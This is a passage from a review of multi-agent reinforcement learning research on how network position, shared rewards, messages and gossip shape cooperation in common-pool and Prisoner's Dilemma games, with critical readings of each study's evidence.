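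### Why the same hub cleans in one variant and free-rides in the other

This is clearest in the star network. Suppose a spell of cleaning makes 12 extra apples grow, and the agents in the field split them equally.

In the neighbour variant, the hub counts everyone's reward. If the hub cleans, the four outer agents eat three extra apples each and the hub counts all 12. It gives up very little by leaving the field, because the outer agents pick most of the apples it would have picked, and it counts those too. An outer agent counts only its own reward and the hub's. If it joins the hub at the river, the 12 extra apples go to the other three outer agents and it counts none of them, so it does better by staying in the field.

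In the bridge variant, the hub counts only its own reward. If it cleans, the extra apples go to other agents, so it gains nothing from cleaning and harvests instead. The outer agents still count their own rewards and the hub's, but now the hub is eating apples. An outer agent that cleans while everyone else harvests counts the hub's three extra apples. If all four outer agents clean, the hub eats all 12 apples and each outer agent counts 12.

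The outer agents therefore free-ride in one variant and clean in the other, although they learn from the same formula in both. Cleaning became worthwhile for them when the hub stopped cleaning and started eating.

The hub's share of the apples fits this account. Converted to a share, the 95% confidence interval for the star in the bridge variant is 45% to 87%, compared with 35% to 42% in Harvest. An outer agent in Harvest can help the hub only by leaving apples for it. In Cleanup it can also clean the river, which makes more apples grow and leaves the hub with one fewer competitor. The Cleanup interval is probably so wide because the number of outer agents that cleaned differed between seeds.

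In both variants, the agents that clean are those whose own reward includes the reward of an agent that eats apples. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) reports a similar arrangement in a small two-agent version of Cleanup, where agents learned how much reward to pass to each other. The apple-eater kept sharing its reward with the cleaner, and their division of labour stayed stable.

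Gao and Ventresca describe the hub that cleans as purely prosocial, but it gives up only apples, as in Harvest. The hub learned to clean much more reliably than it learned to police Harvest, probably in part because cleaning carries no 51-point penalty and the extra apples count toward the hub's total as soon as anyone eats them.

### Cleaners and harvesters inside a triangle

In the triangle variant, the peak and the two eaves agents of the House have the same goal, so it makes no difference to them which of the three cleans. Small accidents early in training probably decide who does, because an agent that happens to clean a little more gets better at cleaning while the others get better at picking apples. Consistent with this, Gao and Ventresca found that the same agent took different roles in different seeds.

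The members can't all go to the river, though, because the cleaners benefit from the apples they produce only if another member eats them, and the two floor corners are also in the field, eating for themselves. In the runs that Gao and Ventresca describe, the House had two cleaners and one harvester in its triangle, the seven-agent network had three cleaners and two harvesters, and the nine-agent network had three cleaners and one harvester.

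The cleaners' scores of 0.98 and above are weaker evidence than they look, because Gao and Ventresca sorted the agents into cleaners and harvesters after seeing how they behaved. Stronger evidence is that the main cleaner came from a triangle in every seed of all three networks. Triangle members make up three of the five agents in the House, five of the seven in the next network and four of the nine in the largest, so if position made no difference, this result would occur only about once in 4,000 attempts.

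In the star, where this variant leaves every agent selfish, no agent settled into a stable role. The agents averaged 0.67 on the index, and Gao and Ventresca say they took up the cleaner's role at random. But selfish agents in the baseline earned only about three points per episode, and an agent that eats three apples needs only six CLEAN actions in 1,000 steps to score 0.67. The score may therefore reflect a lack of apples more than frequent cleaning.

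### Specialisation without a network

Agents in Cleanup often divide into cleaners and harvesters even without a network. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five PPO agents over eight seeds. When every agent added the others' average reward to its own, the group collected 1,530 apples per episode, compared with 248 for selfish agents. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorer of the two ate nothing. All the agents had the same reward formula, and none had a special position. Eight of the nine social reward rules that Mohamed and colleagues tried produced this kind of split.

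Even two agents can split into a cleaner and a free-rider. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) defines a cleaner as an agent that used the CLEAN action at least 50 times per episode. Selfish pairs split into one cleaner and one free-rider in 10 of 10 seeds, and so did pairs that learned from their average reward. In a harder version, where half of all cleaning attempts failed, the equality scores imply that the selfish cleaner got about 17% of the pair's reward, while the cleaner that learned from the average got about 3%. Like the star's hub, the second cleaner had little reason to pick apples because its partner's apples also counted toward the reward it learned from.

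The payoffs of the game help explain these splits. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found that when the four other players clean, a person earns more by free-riding than by joining them, and that Hughes and colleagues' learning agents faced the same temptation. But if nobody cleans, nobody eats. The best choice is often to do what the others are not doing, which leads to a mix of cleaners and free-riders.

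The reward-sharing network therefore makes some agents much more likely than others to end up at the river, but it doesn't create the division of labour in Cleanup. Other differences between agents can also influence who cleans. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), four agents learned from their collective reward, and each always started from the same place on the map. One that started near the orchard came to monopolise the apples, and one that started near the waste did most of the cleaning.

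### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues looked for a rule that would get agents to clean without giving them the group's reward. Their agents compare themselves with the others at every step:

uᵢ = rᵢ − a/(N−1) Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − b/(N−1) Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents and e is a running total of rewards in which older ones count for less. The weight a sets how much an agent loses for being behind the others (envy), and b sets how much it loses for being ahead (guilt). With b = 0.05, an agent whose running total is 8 points higher than each of four others' loses 0.05/4 × (4 × 8) = 0.4 points at every step as long as that gap lasts.

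In Cleanup, agents cooperated when they had guilt, an aversion to being ahead of others. An agent that is ahead can close the gap quickly by cleaning, which makes more apples grow for the others. In groups where all five agents had this aversion, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal, which suggests that guilt works by warning agents early about a cost that would otherwise show up much later. Groups with only a few guilty agents did not cooperate, because the other agents exploited the guilty ones.

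Envy did not help in Cleanup. It gives an agent that has fallen behind a reason to fine those ahead, but a fine discourages free-riding without making cleaning more attractive. Envy worked in Harvest, where the other agents only had to stop overharvesting.

When Mohamed and colleagues gave guilt a large weight, the agents stopped eating altogether, because an agent that had just eaten an apple looked far ahead of a cleaner, even if apples were about to grow for the cleaner too. They corrected this by having each agent estimate the others' rewards and include what they could expect to earn later. These groups collected 1,353 apples, about 12% fewer than the groups that added up everyone's reward, but the poorest agent got about 250 instead of none. The two poorest agents did about half of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. The correction failed when agents could see only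 a 15-by-15 area of squares around themselves, as in the original game.

### Is a full-time cleaner good for the group?

Gao and Ventresca's hub cleans all the time, but a group doesn't necessarily need a full-time cleaner. Wei and colleagues gave pairs of agents both altruism and a preference for equal rewards, and in the harder version both agents cleaned in 9 of 10 seeds. These pairs earned 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 for the pairs that learned from their average reward, although both kinds of pair used the CLEAN action almost equally often.

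Agents can also take turns cleaning. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model wrote the program that controlled ten agents. When its objective was changed from the group's total reward to the reward of the worst-off agent, it wrote a program in which three agents cleaned at a time and the roles rotated every 50 steps. Equality rose from 0.55 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means equal rewards, and the worst-off agent's reward rose from −182 to 296. The group's total hardly fell. This shows that rotation is efficient, but not that reinforcement learners would find it, because the language model wrote the agents' behavior directly.

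When the cleaning falls to fewer agents, the others may be specialising or free-riding. Guo and colleagues separate the two by looking at the total amount of cleaning as well as its distribution. In their teams of language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and apple returns high even as fewer agents cleaned. Teams of GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned less and earned less in later trials. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

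The social contribution index can't distinguish an outer agent in the star that harvests while the hub keeps the river clean from one that harvests the last few apples before the whole system fails, because both score about 0. Measuring the waste removed and the apples collected by the whole group would distinguish the two cases.

### How far the results by position extend

The clearest results come from very small networks with five seeds per condition. The star's hub was the main cleaner in all five seeds, which is good evidence that it tends to take that role. If each agent were equally likely to be the main cleaner, this would happen only about once in 3,000 attempts. The intermediate cases are much less certain. The hub's share of the star's apples in the triangle variant could be from 9% to 41%. The interval for harvesters inside the triangles of the nine-agent network runs from −0.069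 to 0.402, although the index can't go below zero. A few runs with very different scores can produce an interval like that, so some of these "harvesters" may have cleaned a fair amount.

Gao and Ventresca conclude that the three variants rank in the same order on the bridging capacity index in both games. This holds in the star and in the larger networks, but in the House, the triangle and bridge variants were statistically indistinguishable in Cleanup, so their order there is unknown. The 20-agent group fits the pattern, but its confidence intervals and test statistics match three runs per variant, not the five the paper reports.

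In each of these experiments, all the agents also followed the same variant. Real groups presumably mix agents that care about their neighbours with agents that care only about themselves or about a central agent. A hub that counts everyone's reward might not clean if an outer agent also counted everyone's reward, because either of them could then do the cleaning.

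## Reinforcement learners linked by messages, goods or shared reward

Links in Gao and Ventresca's networks pass on only reward. Other researchers have let reinforcement learners exchange messages or goods, so an agent's position can matter in different ways. There are still few such studies. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) points out that much of the research on networks and cooperation has used agents that copy their neighbours.

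### Messages: four valves on one water plant

Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) built a small common-pool game in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*. Four agents each control a valve on a pipe from the same water treatment plant, and each earns reward for the water it delivers to its own sector, such as farming or industry. The plant starts with 0.5 units of water. An open valve draws 0.025 units per step, and a fixed amount c flows in at every step. If the plant runs dry, the episode ends for all agents.

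The water comes back at the same rate however little is left, unlike the apples in Harvest. Four open valves draw 0.1 per step, so at c = 0.1 nobody needs to hold back. At c = 0.055, four open valves empty the plant in about 11 steps, and each agent delivers about 0.28 units in that time. If the agents kept their valves closed 40% of the time, the water would last 100 steps and each would deliver 1.5 units.

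Pretorius and colleagues compared seven learning methods that differ in what the agents exchange:

- IA2C agents learn alone and share nothing.
- NA2C, FPrint and ConseNet agents get information about their neighbours, such as what they observe or how they choose actions, but send no messages.
- DIAL, CommNet and NeurComm agents also learn to send messages. During training, the receiver's errors adjust the sender's network as well as its own, so senders learn to write messages that are useful to the receiver.

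Each agent also adds α times its neighbours' rewards to its own, with α = 0.1 in the main experiments. Linked agents therefore share some reward as well as information.

To test whether the agents faced a dilemma, the team trained them at seven inflow rates and measured restraint, the percentage of time an agent kept its valve closed. Policies with less than 25% restraint counted as defecting, and those with more than 35% as cooperating. The team then mixed the two kinds in groups of four at c = 0.055 and recorded the average payoffs. A mix is an equilibrium if no agent could raise its payoff by switching kinds. The labels are rough, since four agents with barely more than 35% restraint would count as fully cooperative but still empty the plant in about 50 steps.

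The equilibria depended on the learning method. IA2C had two, one with two cooperators and two defectors and the other with four cooperators. Neither was stable, because the group might not return to the same mix if one agent changed its behaviour. With DIAL and CommNet, the equilibrium gave the group its highest average payoff, but cooperators and defectors earned different amounts. Only NeurComm reached a stable equilibrium, with all four agents cooperating. NeurComm removed the dilemma because its agents had no incentive to defect, whatever the others did.

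NeurComm's messages can't fully explain this. When α was zero, only DIAL and CommNet had an equilibrium of full cooperation that was best for both the individual and the group. Some payoffs behind these results also come from very little data, with an effective sample of one in a few cases.

#### The reviewers' objections

One of the reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that Pretorius and colleagues plotted payoffs against the total number of cooperators rather than the number of *other* cooperators. In the earlier example of the four-player fund, if the other three players all give, a player ends with 20 coins by giving and 25 by keeping. Plotting against the total puts the 20 above four cooperators and the 25 above three, so the reader has to compare them diagonally, whereas plotting against the number of other cooperators puts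 both above three.

The reviewer agreed that both plots are correct in principle, and the choice between them doesn't change any payoff. The second plot, in the paper's supplement, shows more clearly that with most methods, defecting was the better choice for an agent only when all the others cooperated, so the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The same reviewer's more serious objection was that the equilibrium may match the best point for the group so well partly because there are so few agents. With four agents, an equilibrium can only fall on a whole number of cooperators from zero to four. If the payoff curves kept their shape in a larger group, the equilibrium for methods such as DIAL would move towards fewer cooperators, while the best point for the group would stay where it was. The objection doesn't apply to NeurComm.

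#### No results by position

Pretorius and colleagues report averages for cooperators, for defectors or for the whole group, but not for agents at particular positions in the network. When all four agents cooperated, NeurComm groups did better in total than groups using the other two messaging methods but divided the water less equally, and they don't report which agents got more. They also don't describe which controllers are linked, and they compare learning methods rather than network shapes. We can't conclude from this paper whether a hub would take more water than a peripheral agent.

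### Gossip from many neighbours or from few

Later studies looked at what agents tell each other about third parties. In *Gossip Agents*, each agent averages its opinions with those of everyone within a set distance. The links change at every step as agents move or change groups, so no agent stays a hub, and the results are for the whole group.

In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the network fixed and described what agents in different positions learned. Ten agents meet in random pairs, and an agent can give up 0.3 to give its partner 0.5. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. It combines its scores with those of its network neighbours before a game and updates its partner's score afterwards. The agents learn both how to score and how to act on the scores, using only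 their rewards from the game. The network doesn't affect who plays whom or whose reward counts, so position can matter only through the scores an agent receives from its neighbours.

When every agent was linked to every other, the agents learned to use the scores as a record of favours. Giving to a partner lowers that partner's score. Two agents that start at zero therefore both give, lowering each other's scores, then both refuse at their next meeting, and then start again.

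In a network with a few hubs, the hub learned much the same pattern. Peripheral agents gave only some of the time if both partners had given at their last meeting, and always gave otherwise. Song and colleagues describe the peripheral agents as more cautious and generally more cooperative. Their explanation is that a hub hears from so many neighbours that it is almost in a fully connected network, while a peripheral agent has to rely more on its own experience.

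This is direct but not strong evidence that position can change how a communicating learner behaves. Song and colleagues illustrate the difference with one hub and one peripheral agent and don't give a cooperation rate for each position. Average cooperation in this kind of network was also very sensitive to the starting scores: 0.726 when they were all 0, 0.48 when they were random and 0.38 when they were all 1. The difference between hub and peripheral agents might also disappear with different starting scores. Since this is a two-player game with no common stock, it can't show whether hubs would overharvest.

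Song and colleagues also tested a hub's effect on others. They put one learner among agents programmed to cooperate only if their partner's score was above 0.5. At the hub, the learner cooperated often enough to earn a good score, which its neighbours passed on. It also gave good scores to agents that cooperated with it, so they began to cooperate with each other. However, the study compared this learner with other learning methods, not with the same learner at the edge of the network, so we don't know how much the hub position contributed.

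Gossip worked less well in larger groups. Average cooperation fell to 0.398 with 30 agents and 0.336 with 60. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip spreads too slowly, since the average path between two agents grows from about 1.6 links to about 3. But all the groups trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may have needed more training. Letting the ten agents misreport their scores also reduced cooperation, from 0.726 to 0.47.

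### Goods: who depends on whom in a supply chain

In *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021) linked agents through a flow of goods. In their gridworld, Supply Chain, four agents each own a processing centre. Items enter at a source and stop at each centre until its owner steps onto it, which earns the owner 1 point and sends the item on. Each time, the centre has a 25% chance of breaking. Repairing it takes two agents, so the owner needs another agent to leave its own centre and help for no points. Without repairs, a centre processes only 4 items on average (1/0.25).

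An agent gets no items while a centre upstream of it is broken, so it has a reason to help the agents upstream. In a typical run with a simple chain, agent 2 learned to help agent 1. Agent 1 then learned to help agent 2, because agent 2 made repairs only when its own centre worked. Agents 3 and 4 later formed a similar pair. In another run, agent 4 was the first to help agent 1, and lasting mutual help appeared only between agents 3 and 4.

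To test whether the help was conditional, Bakker and colleagues replaced agent 3 with one that had never learned to help, and agent 4 stopped helping it. They interpret this as tit-for-tat, but a simpler explanation is that if agent 4's own centre is broken, an item that gets past centre 3 earns agent 4 nothing. Agent 4 then has no reason to repair centre 3, however agent 3 has behaved.

#### Changing the layout

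When Bakker and colleagues moved the centres further apart, group reward fell, but help became more reciprocal. Letting the centres repair themselves made help less reciprocal and did not significantly increase group reward. Agents that always worked at the same centre during training didn't learn to help at all.

In the other experiments, agents changed centres at random between episodes. "Agent 1" in the results therefore means whichever agent was at centre 1, and differences between the numbered agents come from their positions. The average rewards in three branching layouts were:

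| Layout | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feeds 2 and 3; 3 feeds 4 | 125.9 | 4.0 | 55.8 | 48.5 |
| 1 feeds 2; 2 feeds 3 and 4 | 135.7 | 116.7 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 feeds 2 and 3; both feed 4 | 119.4 | 31 | 31 | 17 |

Agent 1 did best every time. All the items pass through its centre first, and everyone else needs it to keep working.

The first layout shows how much an agent benefits from having another agent depend on it. Agents 2 and 3 each receive half of the items that leave centre 1. Agent 4 is downstream of agent 3 and repairs centre 3 to maintain its own supply. Agent 2 has nobody downstream and earns 4.0 points, the same as an agent whose centre is never repaired. Agent 4 has nobody downstream either, but it earns 48.5 because agent 3 returns its help. Agent 1 probably has less reason to return agent 2's help, since two other agents also need centre 1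 to work.

Degree and betweenness do not capture any of this. If we ignore the direction of flow, the first layout is a line, 2–1–3–4. Agents 2 and 4, at its ends, have the same degree and betweenness, yet one earns twelve times as much as the other. The second layout is a star. Its hub, agent 2, earns less than one of the outer agents and far more than the other two. The third is a ring, where every agent has the same degree and betweenness, but agent 1 earns about seven times as much as agent 4.

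The averages for the third layout are less reliable because the runs settled into different patterns. In most runs, agent 1 formed a pair with only one of the two middle agents. The second layout earned the most points in total, even though only 8.5% of its items reached the end of the chain, compared with 26% in the first.

These results give rewards and repairs for each agent separately, and they are good evidence that position in a flow of goods matters. They don't show that hubs or brokers in general earn more or help more, since the agents' earnings followed the direction of flow and not their number of links. Bakker and colleagues do not expect their conclusions to apply generally.

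### Shared reward: three agents and six networks

Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath (2022), in *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the kind of reward-sharing link that Gao and Ventresca later used in Harvest and Cleanup. In their setup, three agents each try to reach any one of three landmarks. Agent 3 is slow and may not reach one in time alone, but the others can push it.

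The agents combine rewards by multiplying them:

total rewardᵢ = Πⱼ rⱼ^wᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i counts agent j's reward and 0 if it doesn't. Agent j's own reward rⱼ is zero unless it is within 0.2 of a landmark. So if agent 1 counts the reward of a stranded agent 3, agent 1's total is zero however well it does itself. If the rewards were summed instead, agent 1 could still do quite well without helping.

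| Network | Whose reward each agent counts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Survivalist | Only its own | Agents 1 and 2 do well; agent 3 does badly |
| Communitarian | Everyone's | All three do about equally well |
| Authoritarian | 1 and 2 count their own and agent 3's; 3 counts its own | Agent 3 gets help before its helpers go to their own landmarks |
| Collapsed authoritarian | All three count only agent 3's | Agent 3 does best; the others get very little |
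| Tribal | Its own and the next agent's, in a circle | All three do about equally well |
| Collapsed tribal | Only the next agent's, in a circle | Agent 3 does best; agent 1 does badly |

In the survivalist network, when agent 3 was in their way, the fast agents pushed it away from a landmark. In the communitarian network, agent 2 learned to push agent 3 towards a landmark before going to its own, and the fast agents earned less than in the survivalist network.

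Haeri and colleagues report rewards for each agent, but we can't learn much about position from them. In four of the six networks, all the agents have equivalent positions, so any difference in their rewards must come from something else, most obviously agent 3's slowness. In the collapsed tribal network, for example, each agent has exactly one other agent working for it, and agent 1 does badly because its helper is agent 3.

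Only the two authoritarian networks have a special position, and the slow agent holds it in both. Agent 3's success in the collapsed version is consistent with Gao and Ventresca's bridge variant, where the hub free-rides and the other agents count its reward along with their own. But a fast agent in that position might not need help. A slow agent elsewhere might not get any, and Haeri and colleagues say in their conclusion that slow agents lower in the hierarchy don't, though they present no results for that arrangement. Giving all three agents the same speed, or moving the slow one through each position, would separate the effects of speed and position.

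The task isn't a social dilemma either, because there is a landmark for every agent and nothing runs out when one succeeds. The experiment shows that shared rewards can lead agents to help one another, but it doesn't test whether an agent in a favoured position would overuse a common resource.

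## Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between neighbours who learn

An agent's position in an interaction network determines how many partners it has and how often it meets each one. This could matter a good deal in a repeated game, because an agent that cooperates gives up some payoff now and benefits only if its partners in later rounds respond to its cooperation.

### Mutual defection on 300 random graphs

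In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained groups of 32 agents by deep Q-learning. Each agent has its own small neural network to estimate Q-values and learns only from its own payoffs. In every round, each agent plays a neighbour drawn at random, and plays extra games if neighbours draw it too.

Two cooperators get 0.2 each, two defectors get −0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 0.3 while its partner gets −0.3. Cooperating therefore always lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 0.5. Before choosing, an agent sees only its opponent's last action, apparently regardless of whom the opponent was playing.

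The agents played on three families of random graph, with 100 graphs in each:

- In Erdős–Rényi graphs, every pair of agents has the same chance of a link, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.
- Watts–Strogatz graphs start as a ring in which everyone has four neighbours. Each link then moves to a random agent with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 1. Moving a few links creates shortcuts across the ring, and the result is a small-world graph.
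- Barabási–Albert graphs grow one agent at a time. Each newcomer links to between one and four existing agents and prefers those that already have many links, which produces hubs.

After 100,000 rounds, graphs with more links generally had more mutual defection. Most Erdős–Rényi graphs with a link probability above 0.2, or about six neighbours per agent, ended in complete mutual defection. In Barabási–Albert graphs, defection rose as each new agent joined with more links, raising the average from about two neighbours to seven. In Watts–Strogatz graphs, where the average stays at four, defection rose less clearly as more links were rewired.

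Defection also rose as the average path length fell. Average path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs.

| Graph family | Mutual defection with short paths | Mutual defection with long paths |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Above 80% below a path length of 2.5, with one exception | No threshold given |
| Barabási–Albert | Above 80% in many graphs below 2.5 | At most 60% above 3 |
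| Watts–Strogatz | Reached over 90% below 3 | Below 60% above 3.5 |

Even on the better graphs, agents did not cooperate much. If 60% of games end in mutual defection, the other 40% still include some in which one player exploits the other. The Erdős–Rényi family also contains few sparse graphs, since only about one in nine had a link probability below 0.2.

### Why more neighbours might mean more defection

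An agent that sees only its opponent's last action has four possible strategies. A cooperator always cooperates and a defector always defects. A retaliator copies its opponent's last action, and a reverser does the opposite. Against a single opponent, a retaliator plays tit-for-tat.

How an agent should treat a tit-for-tat partner depends on the discount factor γ, which makes each payoff worth γ times as much as the same payoff one step earlier. Son and colleagues compare three ways of playing:

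- An agent that always cooperates gets 0.2 every time, which adds up to 0.2/(1 − γ).
- An agent that alternates, starting with defection, gets 0.3 and −0.3 in turn. This adds up to (0.3 − 0.3γ)/(1 − γ²), or 0.3/(1 + γ).
- An agent that always defects gets 0.3 once and −0.2 from then on, for a total of 0.3 − 0.2γ/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
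| 0.99 | 20 | 0.151 | −19.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.222 | 0.273 | 0.278 |

The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is by far the best choice. At a discount factor of 0.2, all three choices are equally good, and below that their ranking reverses.

Son and colleagues argue that having more neighbours has the same effect as lowering the discount factor. An agent with many neighbours is more likely to meet a different strategy in its next game, so it plays fewer games in a row against retaliators and has less reason to cooperate. If this is right, hubs should defect more than peripheral agents.

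### Is the effect large enough?

The argument gives a direction but no size, and the size is easy to work out from the payoffs. An agent that cooperates gives up 0.1 now. If its next opponent is a retaliator, that opponent will cooperate when it would otherwise have defected, which is worth 0.5. If the next opponent is a reverser, the agent loses 0.5 instead. Cooperating therefore pays when

γ × (chance of meeting a retaliator next − chance of meeting a reverser next) > 0.2

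This condition doesn't depend on the number of neighbours. A hub whose neighbours are all retaliators has as much reason to cooperate as a peripheral agent with one retaliating neighbour, because the next neighbour the hub meets will respond to the hub's last move.

The more neighbours an agent has, the closer its prospects are to the population average. Suppose the four strategies are equally common when training starts. A hub then meets about as many reversers as retaliators and does best by defecting. Of the agents with a single neighbour, about a quarter face a retaliator and would do best by cooperating. The prediction therefore holds early in training. But if retaliators came to outnumber reversers by more than about a fifth of the population, hubs would do best by cooperating, while a peripheral agent whose only neighbour was a defector would still defect.

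The argument might seem stronger if retaliators responded only to how an agent had treated them personally, since an agent with many neighbours would wait longer for each response. With k neighbours drawn at random, the wait reduces the value of the response by a factor of

(γ/k) / (1 − γ + γ/k)

For an agent linked to all 31 others, this is 0.76, and it would fall to 0.2 only with nearly 400 neighbours. On either reading, a large neighbourhood alone doesn't make defection the better choice in these graphs.

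The agents may still fail to learn the more rewarding strategy. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained Q-learners on a square lattice with payoffs of 1.1, 1, 0 and −0.1. The same tit-for-tat calculation gives a discount factor threshold of about 0.09 for their game, yet cooperation was negligible at any discount factor of 0.7 or below. If Q-learners need a much higher discount factor than the one calculated, a modest drop might stop them cooperating.

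How high the discount factor must be depends on the setting. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), two deep Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.6 moved from always defecting to Pavlov, a cooperative strategy that repeats an action that went well and otherwise switches. To play Pavlov, an agent must know both its own last action and its partner's. Son and colleagues' agents don't see their own last action, even though a retaliating neighbour will respond to it. This probably makes the benefits of cooperating harder to learn, whatever the number of neighbours.

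Cooperation also depends on the learning rate. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, conclude that cooperation is strongest when agents both give weight to future rewards and retain past experience.

#### Keeping or shuffling the neighbours

An older experiment comes closer to testing whether repeated meetings matter. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, placed 100 simulated learners on a ring and either left them in place or shuffled their positions after every round. When each agent had two neighbours and a partner gained six times what the cooperator gave up, agents that stayed in place cooperated more than those that were shuffled. This difference shrank as the number of neighbours grew, and there was little or none when the partner gained only twice what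 the cooperator gave up.

That fits the idea that repeated meetings count for less in a large neighbourhood. However, these learners have no discount factor. They become more likely to repeat an action if it earned more than a fixed target and less likely if it earned less. The number of neighbours can therefore affect cooperation among agents that never look ahead. Ezaki and Masuda attribute the advantage to cooperators ending up next to one another, which shuffling prevents. Every agent on their ring has the same number of links, so the experiment can't compare hubs with peripheral agents.

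### Why small-world graphs need a second argument

Moving links around in the Watts–Strogatz networks shortens the paths between agents but leaves the average number of neighbours at four, so the number of neighbours can't explain the results. In the original ring of 32 agents, two agents are about 4.4 links apart on average, and shortcuts bring them closer. Son and colleagues argue that when one agent turns to defection, its neighbours adapt first, then their neighbours, and so on. On this account, defection reaches everyone sooner when paths are shorter.

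The speed at which defection spreads would explain only a delay, though. If defection eventually reaches everyone, graphs with long paths should catch up within 100,000 rounds, since defection has only four or five links to cross. Path length can affect the final outcome only if something stops defection from spreading, such as groups of cooperators that hold out against it.

Moving links also breaks up most of the triangles in the original ring, where half of all pairs of an agent's neighbours are linked to each other. Some agents end up with more than four neighbours and others with fewer, so the first argument might still apply to them even though the average number of neighbours hasn't changed.

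Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rule out some of these explanations for a related case. They trained 900 agents on networks that averaged four links per agent. Cooperation survived on a square grid but disappeared on a random network in which every agent had exactly four neighbours. Uneven degrees can't explain this difference, and neither can triangles, since a square grid has none. Path length could explain it, because agents are about 15 links apart on the grid and only five or six in the random network. The grid's many loops of four agents could also explain it, which would fit Weng and Lee's explanation that the grid helps agents coordinate locally.

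All 900 agents shared one neural network, so they couldn't learn different rules for different positions. The experiment supports the view that the number of neighbours isn't all that matters, but it can't show what a hub would learn.

### What a breakdown by degree would show

Son and colleagues report mutual defection for whole graphs, so higher defection in a dense graph could come from its hubs, its peripheral agents or all its agents. The study includes pictures of single runs, with each agent coloured by its most common outcome, but these don't show which agents are responsible, because an agent's outcome also depends on its partners. A count of mutual defection also leaves out a lone cooperator among defectors.

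The most useful figure would plot each agent's own rate of cooperation in the last 100 rounds against its degree within the same Barabási–Albert graph. If the discount-factor argument is right, the rate should fall as degree rises.

A second comparison would take agents with the same degree from different graphs. If behaviour depends on an agent's own number of neighbours, an agent with four neighbours should behave much the same in a sparse graph as in a dense one. If it defects far more in the dense graph, the surrounding graph is the more likely cause. Among Watts–Strogatz graphs, the same comparison would separate the effect of path length from that of uneven degrees.

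Hubs also play more games, which complicates any such breakdown. In a five-agent star, all four outer agents draw the hub as a partner every round, and the hub draws one of them. The hub therefore plays five games per round and an outer agent averages 1.25, so the hub gathers four times as much experience. A fair test would give every agent the same number of games, or at least record how many each one played. Son and colleagues have published their code, so neither change would require a new design.

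### Hubs that learn to defect

Ku and colleagues report cooperation by node degree. They placed Q-learners on Barabási–Albert networks for 2 million rounds and averaged the results over 50 runs. In every round, each agent sees how many of its neighbours cooperated in the previous round, chooses one action to play against all of them, and receives the average payoff.

Agents with four links cooperated most and hubs almost never cooperated, the reverse of the usual result for agents that imitate each other. The hubs defected for very long stretches and rarely cooperated for more than a moment.

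This result agrees with the prediction that hubs defect more, but it doesn't support the explanation behind it. These agents meet all their neighbours in every round, so a hub doesn't wait longer for a response, and its incentive to cooperate doesn't shrink as it gains links. Cooperating lowers its payoff by an average of 0.1 per neighbour, and a neighbour's cooperation raises it by 1.1, so the hub gains overall if about one neighbour in ten responds by cooperating in the next round. The discount-factor argument also predicts that agents with the fewest neighbours cooperate most, but here agents with two links cooperated less than those with four.

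Ku and colleagues explain this by arguing that hubs have too much to learn. An agent with three neighbours faces four possible situations, from no cooperating neighbours to three. A hub with 40 neighbours faces 41 and rarely encounters most of them, so it never learns what to do in each. Agents with very few neighbours, by contrast, have too little information.

The lattice results offer some support for this. Agents with 12 neighbours kept switching actions, rarely cooperated twice in a row, and seemed never to have settled on a policy. A higher learning rate, which lets agents learn from fewer examples, increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods and reduced it in small ones.

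An agent that hasn't learned anything should act more or less at random and cooperate about half the time. The hubs defected almost constantly, which looks more like a settled preference. Having too many situations to learn may explain the unstable behaviour of agents with 12 neighbours better than it explains the hubs. An experiment could test this by showing every agent only whether few, some or most of its neighbours cooperated. If hubs with just three situations to learn still defected, the number of situations would not be the cause of their defection.

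The low cooperation among lattice agents with few neighbours may also have a simpler explanation. Each agent draws its own neighbours, so a link apparently need not run both ways. When each agent has one neighbour, chosen from the four nearest agents, the chance that this neighbour has also chosen it is one in four. Otherwise, the neighbour can't respond to it. With four neighbours each, every link is mutual. Some of the rise in cooperation up to three or four neighbours could therefore come from agents being able to respond to each other rather than from better information. This doesn't affect the Barabási–Albert networks, where all links are mutual.

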